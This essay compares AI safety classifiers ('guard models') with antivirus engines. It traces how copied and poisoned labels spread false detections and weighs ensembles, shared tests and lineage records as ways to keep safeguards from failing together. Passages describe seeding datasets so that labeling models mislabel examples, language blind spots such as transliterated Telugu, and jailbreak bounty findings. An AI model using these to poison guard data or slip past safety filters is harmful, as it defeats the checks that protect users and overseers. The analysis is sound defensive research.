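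Guard models differ most from shared software in how they can be repaired. OpenSSL's developers could fix Heartbleed by adding a check on message length, and they could confirm from the code that this closed the hole. A guard model's blind spot can't be traced to a single line of code. If the model misses harmful requests in Telugu, its developer can add Telugu examples and retrain it, but a different spelling of the same request may still get through.

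Retraining can also change verdicts unrelated to Telugu. When Xue and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse fewer harmless requests, it also refused fewer harmful ones. Software patches sometimes introduce new flaws too, but programmers can usually see which code they have changed. A guard's developer has to test the whole model again, and if the tests miss a new flaw, the update that closes the gap in Telugu will introduce that flaw at both the hospital and the bank.

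## How antivirus companies copied one another's detections

Antivirus software is a closer precedent for guard models than the computers in the 2003 debate, which ran the same program, because rival antivirus companies built separate products that still made some of the same mistakes. An antivirus engine, the part of a product that examines files, is a classifier that labels each file as malicious or clean. Companies copied some of these labels from one another, and several experiments around 2010 showed how a false label could spread.

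### How one verdict becomes many

VirusTotal is a website that runs a suspicious file through many companies' antivirus engines at once. *Man, Myth, Malware and Multi-Scanning* (Harley and Canto, 2011) reports that it started in 2004 with 11 engines and had 43 by July 2011. It now uses more than 70 scanners and blocklists. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the results go to the person who submitted the file and to the companies behind the engines, which use them to improve their products.

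A company normally also receives any file that its own engine passed but at least one other engine flagged. An administrator at the antivirus company ESET quoted this rule in a forum thread, *Hows ESET related to Virus Total*. The rule sends each company malware it may have missed, but it can also spread mistakes. Suppose one company wrongly flags a harmless printer driver. VirusTotal sends the driver to the companies that passed it, and one of them adds a detection without checking. The next scan shows two companies flagging the driver, which may be enough to convince a third to flag it too.

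If four of five antivirus companies copied the fifth company's verdict, the five verdicts are no better evidence than one, even though they look like independent confirmation.

Companies also had a commercial reason to copy. Magazines ordered tests with hundreds of thousands of files, too many for the testers to examine, so they often relied on other scanners' verdicts to decide which files were malicious. A product that correctly passed a clean file could lose points if competitors had flagged the file.

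### Three experiments with harmless files

Magnus Kalkuhl, an analyst at the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, described two experiments in Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. Boris Sharov, the head of Kaspersky's competitor Dr.Web, described a third to KrebsOnSecurity (2015).

| Who ran it | Harmless files | Who flagged them first | Who flagged them later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A German computer magazine, 2009 | 1 | Kaspersky, at the magazine's request | More than 20 scanners, some months later |
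| Kaspersky, by early 2010 | 20 | Kaspersky, which deliberately flagged 10 | Up to 14 other companies, after ten days |
| Dr.Web, by 2012 | 2 | Seven products, unprompted | Half of the products, a week later |

Later accounts often merge the first two. KrebsOnSecurity, for example, credits the magazine with ten files and Kaspersky's result.

Kaspersky's figure of 14 is a maximum. ESET objected on its blog, WeLiveSecurity, that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. Another company had flagged them all, but only as "suspicious" and only in its online scanner. Kalkuhl accepted that some detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, rules that flag a file for looking unusual. The ten files without a false detection could have shown how often that happened, but his account gives no results for them. He also admitted that other companies' verdicts had sometimes influenced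 Kaspersky's own.

A journalist reported that at least two products later flagged a trivial new program made with the same settings and compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program). ESET raised the more worrying possibility that a company had started to treat such files as suspicious because of Kaspersky's false detections. If so, the false labels had affected files that Kaspersky never labeled.

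The two companies also disagreed about the remedy. Kalkuhl blamed cheap tests that only scan files, and wanted tests that run them. ESET answered that companies and testers simply had to check their samples. Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley then published a joint statement on Securelist, *Cascading false positives*, which called for tests that run fewer files, all properly checked.

Dr.Web's experiment is weaker evidence of copying. Dr.Web slightly modified two clean files and sent them to a testing laboratory, but never flagged them itself. The first seven products to flag the files may have reacted to the modification. The later increase in detections suggests that others followed them, but the only source is the recollection of a competitor who was complaining about copying.

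### Poisoned files and the accusation against Kaspersky

If companies copy labels without checking them, an attacker can plant a false one. On March 7, 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software wrongly flagged a Brother printer installer and two other legitimate programs, which affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected the detections within eight hours. Jia and Batchelder reported in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that someone had poisoned the company's automated systems on March 6 by adding bad code to a legitimate file. The software then mistook the original file for the altered copy.

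In *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) said that Microsoft was receiving thousands of such files and false reports every month, and that the attacks exploited the way antivirus companies share samples.

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly causing false detections at Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other rivals for more than ten years, most actively from 2009 to 2013. They said co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies that he believed were copying his software.

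Kaspersky denied this. In a statement to Quartz for *The Russian internet security firm Kaspersky is accused of sabotaging its rivals*, it said that it had run only the public experiment with 20 harmless files, and that it too had been a victim of poisoned files in 2012. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to Microsoft's printer incident, and an Avast executive suspected malware writers. The dispute remains unresolved. Microsoft's Dennis Batchelder told Reuters that the culprit's identity didn't really matter, because the whole industry had built its systems on trust.

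### How closely the engines agree

The experiments used 23 files in total. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) followed 14,423 files that were new to VirusTotal in August 2018. Sixty-five engines scanned every file daily for about 13 months, and the paper compared their verdicts and the days on which those verdicts changed.

Sixteen engines fell into five groups whose members behaved almost identically. In the largest group, of six engines, pairs gave nearly the same sequence of verdicts on an average of 98% of the files. About half of the files started with a clean verdict from every engine, so some agreement was to be expected. But engines that worked independently would rarely change their verdicts on the same days.

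Shared ownership and licensing explain much of this similarity. In three of the five groups, the engines came from one company or one product licensed the other's engine. *MalDICT* (2023) found 11 products that used Bitdefender's engine to some degree. A customer who compared two of them could mistake results from the same engine for independent results.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for engines that tended to change a verdict within a week after another engine made the same change. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit often followed others, but no single engine led all the rest. The researchers caution that this may not be copying, because two companies may use the same outside blocklist and one may react more slowly. In a shorter test on Android apps, the engines that had followed others tended to lead.

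Engines can also share a mistake without copying it. The researchers made 80 versions of two harmless programs by scrambling their code, which legitimate companies also do to protect their software. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least one version, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them, but the engines raised almost no false alarms on 156 harmless programs with ordinary code. Many companies had apparently learned to treat scrambled code as a sign of malware, much as some AI safety classifiers treat an apology as a sign of safety.

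In *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022) analyzed 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016. They estimated that direct links, such as copying, licensing or common ownership, could account for about 61% of the agreement among 93 engines. This estimate led them to doubt the common view that such links were the main explanation for the engines' correlated verdicts.

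That figure is not an estimate of copying. The files came from a malware collection, so two engines could agree because both were right, and Joyce and colleagues did not use a null model to account for this.

Errors in these verdicts can also reach other researchers' data. Zhu and colleagues found 93 papers that explained how they turned VirusTotal's results into labels, and 50 counted a file as malicious if even one engine flagged it. Requiring more engines to flag a file helps only if the engines are reasonably independent. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool for labeling malware, therefore counts matching labels from related engines as one vote.

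### Why companies kept sharing

By 2011, antivirus laboratories were receiving hundreds of thousands of different malicious programs a day, according to Harley and Canto, so no company could examine them all by hand. Sharing let companies protect customers from new threats before their own analysts had seen the files. Zhu and colleagues tested antivirus engines on 120 disguised copies of ransomware, and the engines detected more of them after three months than on the first day. Sharing may have contributed, though companies also improve their engines on their own.

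If a rival's new detections are right 99 times out of 100 and checking each one takes a day, a company that copies 100 of them without checking blocks 99 malicious files a day sooner and wrongly blocks one clean file. Copying is worthwhile if hardly anyone uses the clean file, but not if it is a popular printer installer or if the mistake disables the computer, as in the CrowdStrike outage. A company can keep most of the benefit by first comparing each suspected file with a collection of known clean files. Sharov described such checks as part of any good antivirus product.

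### What the industry changed

Leading antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare incidents and plan a response. AVG had set up filters for doctored files, and Kaspersky said it had improved its defenses. Security executives told Reuters that false alarms were much less of a problem by 2015, partly because companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it.

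A year later, VirusTotal began requiring any company that wanted other engines' results to add its own scanner to the public site (*Maintaining a healthy community*, 2016). VirusTotal said the aim was to prevent abuse. The rule excludes companies that only take results, but a company that contributes a scanner can still copy other engines' detections.

It is less clear whether copying itself declined. Joyce and colleagues found that direct links between engines explained a slowly growing share of their agreement up to 2016, and Zhu and colleagues still found nearly identical engines in 2018 and 2019. Neither study separates copying from licensing and other links. The executives' accounts suggest that companies got better at catching false labels, which they could have done while copying as much as before.

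### Guards that learn another model's labels

A developer who trains a safety classifier on labels written by a language model is also copying that model's verdicts, and such labels are common in safety datasets. If the model labels questions about renewing a prescription as harmful, classifiers that several companies train on its labels may learn to block those questions. A hospital that tries three of these classifiers will find that they agree, and may take the agreement as confirmation that the questions are harmful.

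An attacker could exploit the same dependence by seeding a public dataset with examples that the labeling model is likely to mislabel. The antivirus incidents are only indirect evidence of this risk, since none of them involved a guard model.

An antivirus company can copy another's verdict on a single file within days and withdraw it within hours. A guard is instead trained on thousands of labels, so one wrong label has little effect. But if the labeling model makes the same mistake throughout, the guard may repeat it on requests that nobody has labeled, and the developer has to retrain the guard to correct it.

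VirusTotal mostly shared files that at least one engine had flagged, so copying spread false alarms but reduced the amount of malware that companies missed. A labeling model, however, passes on both its false alarms and its misses. If it labels harmful requests in transliterated Telugu as harmless, every guard model trained on those labels may learn to let such requests through.

Labels for guards are also harder to check. An analyst can run a suspicious file on an isolated computer and watch what it does. A reviewer judging whether a request is harmful has to understand the language and often has to consider the context and the operator's policy. This difficulty is also why developers copy labels. A small team can use a language model to label a new kind of jailbreak in an afternoon, which protects its users much sooner than waiting for human reviewers would.

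Researchers could repeat Kaspersky's experiment with guards. They would write two similar sets of harmless prompts, falsely label one set as harmful, and use the labels to train guards with different base models. They would then compare how often the guards block each set to measure how reliably the false labels spread. They could also test the guards on new prompts that resemble the mislabeled ones, to see whether the guards had learned to block harmless requests that were not in the data.

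## Ways to combine common tests with varied safeguards

Antivirus companies kept sharing samples but became more careful about which labels they accepted. AI developers could try a similar compromise by sharing tests, data or warnings while keeping safeguards that fail on different requests. Six arrangements aim to do this, and some have stronger evidence than others.

### One test for many guards

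The hospital and the bank could run different guards and give both the same test. This takes work because each guard takes input in its own format, and some return a yes or no while others return a score or a list of harm categories. *Introducing any-guardrail* describes software from Mozilla.ai, which makes open-source AI tools. The software handles these differences, so a developer can switch guards by changing a name in the code. If someone found a gap in the hospital's guard, the hospital could switch to another without rebuilding its chatbot.

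Mozilla.ai used the tool for a small comparison, *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. Three language models answered 30 questions about asylum in English and the same 30 in Farsi. Three guards then scored each answer twice, against English and Farsi versions of the same policy. Glider's two scores for the same answer differed by at least 2 points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which model had answered. FlowJudge's scores differed that much in at most 3.3% of cases, but it was lenient, scoring answers 0.4 to 1.2 points higher on average than the human reviewer did. The team had only one reviewer and ran these two guards only once.

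Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* applied a common test on a larger scale, giving many guards the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. Artificial Analysis ran the test in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of the guards. The published results are averages, so a buyer can't see whether two guards miss the same prompts. Every guard classified every prompt, so publishing the individual verdicts would show this with little extra work.

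Supporters of diversity could object that a common ranking leads buyers to make similar choices. *TRACE* found that guards built on Qwen models generally detected unsafe content better than guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. Buyers who followed that result would all choose guards built on Qwen. Developers might also tune their guards to the test, as they might with FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, though held-out prompts would make this harder.

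### One guard with many policies

With gpt-oss-safeguard, the hospital and the bank can each apply their own written policy to the same model without retraining it. Supporters of standardization like this arrangement because everyone still tests and repairs one model.

But a new policy cannot fix a weakness in how the shared weights process a message. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard on harmful instructions to robots, such as turning on a stove where a cat likes to sit. The model missed 69% of them under a policy written from Llama Guard's harm categories and 74% under one written from WildGuard's. At one of three levels of wording, it flagged none of the 51 instructions under either policy. The threshold for flagging was extremely close to the maximum score, so a lower one might have caught more.

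A guard may also fail to adjust its verdicts when the policy changes. *LPG* (2026) took unsafe examples and deleted the rule that each one broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard designed for policies written by its users, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested five guards that accept policies and ten leading general models, and found them far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another.

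*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a policy without changing its meaning also reversed some verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini was the judge least sensitive to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another. Two companies with different policies will therefore get somewhat different errors from the same guard, but neither can predict or choose them.

The method takes a lot of computing power too. OpenAI says its internal version used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. It also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

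### Guards chosen for different errors

An ensemble combines several classifiers, for example by averaging their scores. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that developers of earlier guard ensembles assumed the members would fail on different requests, but did not measure whether they did.

For example, NVIDIA's original Aegis project proposed a "no-regret" ensemble of safety experts, according to *Opir*. Such an ensemble adjusts during use and, over time, does nearly as well as its best single member. This accuracy guarantee could hold even if all the members shared a blind spot.

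Anthropic's classifier and probe are still the best evidence. Their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, even though Cunningham and colleagues had trained the probe to reproduce another classifier's scores. The final system added only 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's older classifiers did, because the probe reuses numbers that Claude has already calculated. The researchers chose the ensemble's weights on the same data they used to report the result, which slightly favors the ensemble, but equal weights did almost as well.

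GuardNet, which averages the scores of three small networks, is much weaker evidence. Neves and colleagues report that it had an F1 score of 0.92 on their 50 prompts, compared with 0.87 for its best single network, but tuning the threshold gave them a larger gain.

Every member of an ensemble needs its own tests and updates, which is the main objection from supporters of standardization. A new member can also do harm. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Llama 2, 53 of 100 prompts succeeded with the perturbation vote in place and 42 succeeded with no safeguard, though the difference could be due to chance. People who trace common failure to the models themselves would add that some requests will be hard for every member.

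### Which second guard to buy

Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful requests to the hospital's guard, and it misses 100. The hospital is considering two guards to run alongside it. Guard B was trained on the same data as the current guard and is slightly more accurate. Guard C was trained on different data and is much less accurate.

| Second guard | Misses among the 900 requests already caught | Misses among the 100 already missed | Total misses | Requests that pass both guards |
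|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, same data | 10 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| C, different data | 160 | 40 | 200 | 40 |

Guard C blocks 60 of the requests that the current guard misses, while B blocks only 30. C's other 160 misses don't matter here because the current guard already blocks those requests.

C is the better choice if it misses fewer than 70 of those 100 requests. If its errors were independent of the current guard's, it would miss the same share of those 100 as of all harmful requests, so it could miss almost 70% overall and still do better than B. In practice, many requests that are hard for one guard are also hard for others, which is why C misses 40% of the 100 in this example but only 20% of the whole test. If C's training data didn't help with the hard requests, C might miss 80 of the 100, and the hospital should buy B.

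False alarms can reverse the decision. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that B wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of harmless requests while C blocks an extra 2%. In a million requests, C would stop 30 more harmful ones than B but turn away about 15,000 more harmless ones, or 500 for each extra harmful request stopped. The hospital could avoid turning away most of these harmless requests by having a person or a slower classifier review what C flags, instead of blocking it immediately.

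Published accuracy figures would make B look better in every respect. To find out which guard adds more, the hospital has to run all three on the same requests and record each verdict. It also needs enough requests that the current guard missed. If there were only 10, and C blocked six of them and B three, the difference could easily be luck.

### Training models not to fail together

A developer could also try to build this variety into training. In the November 2026 paper *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold ask whether someone with a single dataset can train several accurate models that are rarely all wrong on the same input.

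The main theorem applies to training methods with a particular kind of stability. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. Suppose a developer repeats the same random choices on two different samples of data, and the resulting models disagree about an input with probability at most ρ. Let q be the chance that a single model misjudges that input. The developer then trains k models on one sample, with new random choices each time. If q is below one half, the following holds with probability at least 1 − √ρ:

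chance that all k models misjudge the input ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 10% and ρ at 1%, the expression in parentheses is 0.3. For at least 90% of possible samples, three models all fail together at most 2.7% of the time, and five at most 0.24%. For two models the limit is 9%, only slightly below a single model's 10% failure rate.

This stability takes a lot of data, because the amount needed grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/ρ². The paper concludes that a developer who wants only a few models, and has no other use for the stability, is better off training each one on separate data.

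The paper also proves a limit that matters more for the Telugu problem. If a kind of request makes up a share p of all requests, a random sample of n requests contains no example of that kind with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a kind that appears once in 10,000 requests, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of including none. Lowering that chance to 1% takes about 46,000 requests. If the sample has no example, every model can fail on that kind of request, however many models the developer trains.

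Sharing a base model also makes guards more likely to miss the same requests. Suppose half of all base models handle Telugu well, and guards built on them miss 10% of harmful Telugu requests, while guards built on the other half miss 90%. Five guards on separately chosen base models would all miss a harmful request about 3% of the time. If all five used one base model, chosen at random, that would rise to about 30%, even if each guard had its own safety data.

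The paper has no experiments, doesn't consider attackers, and assumes that every input has one correct label. That assumption doesn't fit real guards well, because a request that breaks the bank's rules may be acceptable at the hospital. Supporters of standardization would also object that testers would have to check several models.

### Telling two brands from two safeguards

A hospital looking for a guard like C can't rely on brand names. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) built a new guard in Australia by further training the smallest Qwen3Guard, using 1,000 cases from WildGuard, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. A company that ran it beside Qwen3Guard would have guards from two continents, but one would be derived from the other.

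Existing datasets also reappear under new names. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) released, under its own name, a collection of 97,000 examples translated into Chinese from ToxicChat, WildGuardMix, PolyGuard, XSTest and BeaverTails. Artificial Analysis' comparison includes XSTest, so training a guard on the Chinese collection means training it on translations of test items.

Guards and tests can also share a list of harms. *ExpGuard* notes that Llama Guard 2 follows categories aligned with those of MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark. A harm missing from that list could be missing from both the guard and the test.

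Developers could give buyers a record of each guard's lineage. A useful record would name the base model, the training datasets and any earlier datasets they drew on, the models that wrote or labeled examples, and the tests the developer used to choose the final version. It could also list supported languages. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), for example, lists eight for Llama Guard 3, including Hindi but not Telugu.

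Mozilla.ai already publishes machine-readable information about every guard its tool supports. Its *Taxonomy* page lists what this covers: what a guard detects, where in a conversation it works, the form of its verdict and how it runs. Developers can filter guards by vendor, as the *AnyGuardrail* page explains, but not by base model or training data. Adding those two fields would be easy for open guards. Companies with private data may refuse to fill them in, partly because attackers could also use the answers to work out which guards are likely to share a weakness.

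The evidence that such records would reduce common failure is indirect. Small chatbots built from the same base model had much more similar blind spots than chatbots built from separate ones, so knowing the base model should help a buyer. But Anthropic's probe was trained on another classifier's scores and still complemented its partner. People on the third side of the debate would also point out that two guards can both fail on a hard request even if their records show nothing in common. The hospital can therefore use a lineage record to choose which pairs of guards to test first, but not as a substitute for testing them.

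### Reporting flaws and repairing them

Lineage records would also help people decide whom to warn. If a tester found an error in WildGuardMix, the records would list every guard trained on that dataset.

Current schemes, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes for jailbreaks and the Frontier Model Forum's proposed severity rating, mostly cover the leading companies' own models. Open guard models pose a further difficulty because their developers often don't know who has downloaded them.

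Anthropic's record gives some evidence that finding and fixing flaws works. Testers in its bounty program found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on an earlier system. Some existed because separate classifiers checked the prompt and the answer, so the company switched to one that reads both together. Across three later versions, testers found eight in about 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. Chance alone would not usually produce so large a gap, but the bounty rules and test questions also changed. Experts outside the program still found universal jailbreaks for one of the later versions.

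Reporting a flaw in an open guard does not by itself fix the copies that companies have already downloaded. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for analyzing policies, illustrates the general problem with a law on incident reporting. Under that law, a company could report a harmful system and leave it running, because the authority would have no power to stop it. The paper suggests giving the authority that power and warns that more reporting forms would not help. For guards, a hospital's contract with its software supplier could set a deadline for installing fixes.

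A common interface would make warnings more useful. A tester who found the Telugu gap in one guard could run the same requests through every other guard that any-guardrail supports, then privately tell the developers of those that failed. Each developer could write its own fix, so the guards would stay different. Supporters of diversity would still worry that a widely used guard could stay unfixed for days or months. Those who look for deeper causes would expect a new spelling to reopen the gap.

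### The six arrangements compared

Researchers have directly measured how much the errors of working safeguards overlap for only one of the six arrangements, ensembles. The evidence for the other five concerns accuracy, consistency or repair, or consists of mathematical proof.

| Arrangement | What stays common | What varies | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Test requests, scoring and interface | Guards | Comparisons reveal large differences between guards, but usually not which requests they both miss |
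| One guard with many policies | Weights, and so the ability to understand a message | Written rules | Similar miss rates under two policies in one test, and unreliable rule-following in others |
| Ensembles | Sometimes the training data | Type of classifier, or the evidence it reads | Good for Anthropic's probe and classifier, weak for GuardNet |
| Training against joint failure | One dataset, or the source of several samples | Random choices or samples | Proofs for simple classifiers, with no experiments |
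| Lineage disclosure | Format of the record | Base models and data, if buyers use the record | Indirect, from studies of related models |
| Flaw reporting | Warnings and severity ratings | Guards and repairs | Fewer serious weaknesses at one company after redesigns |
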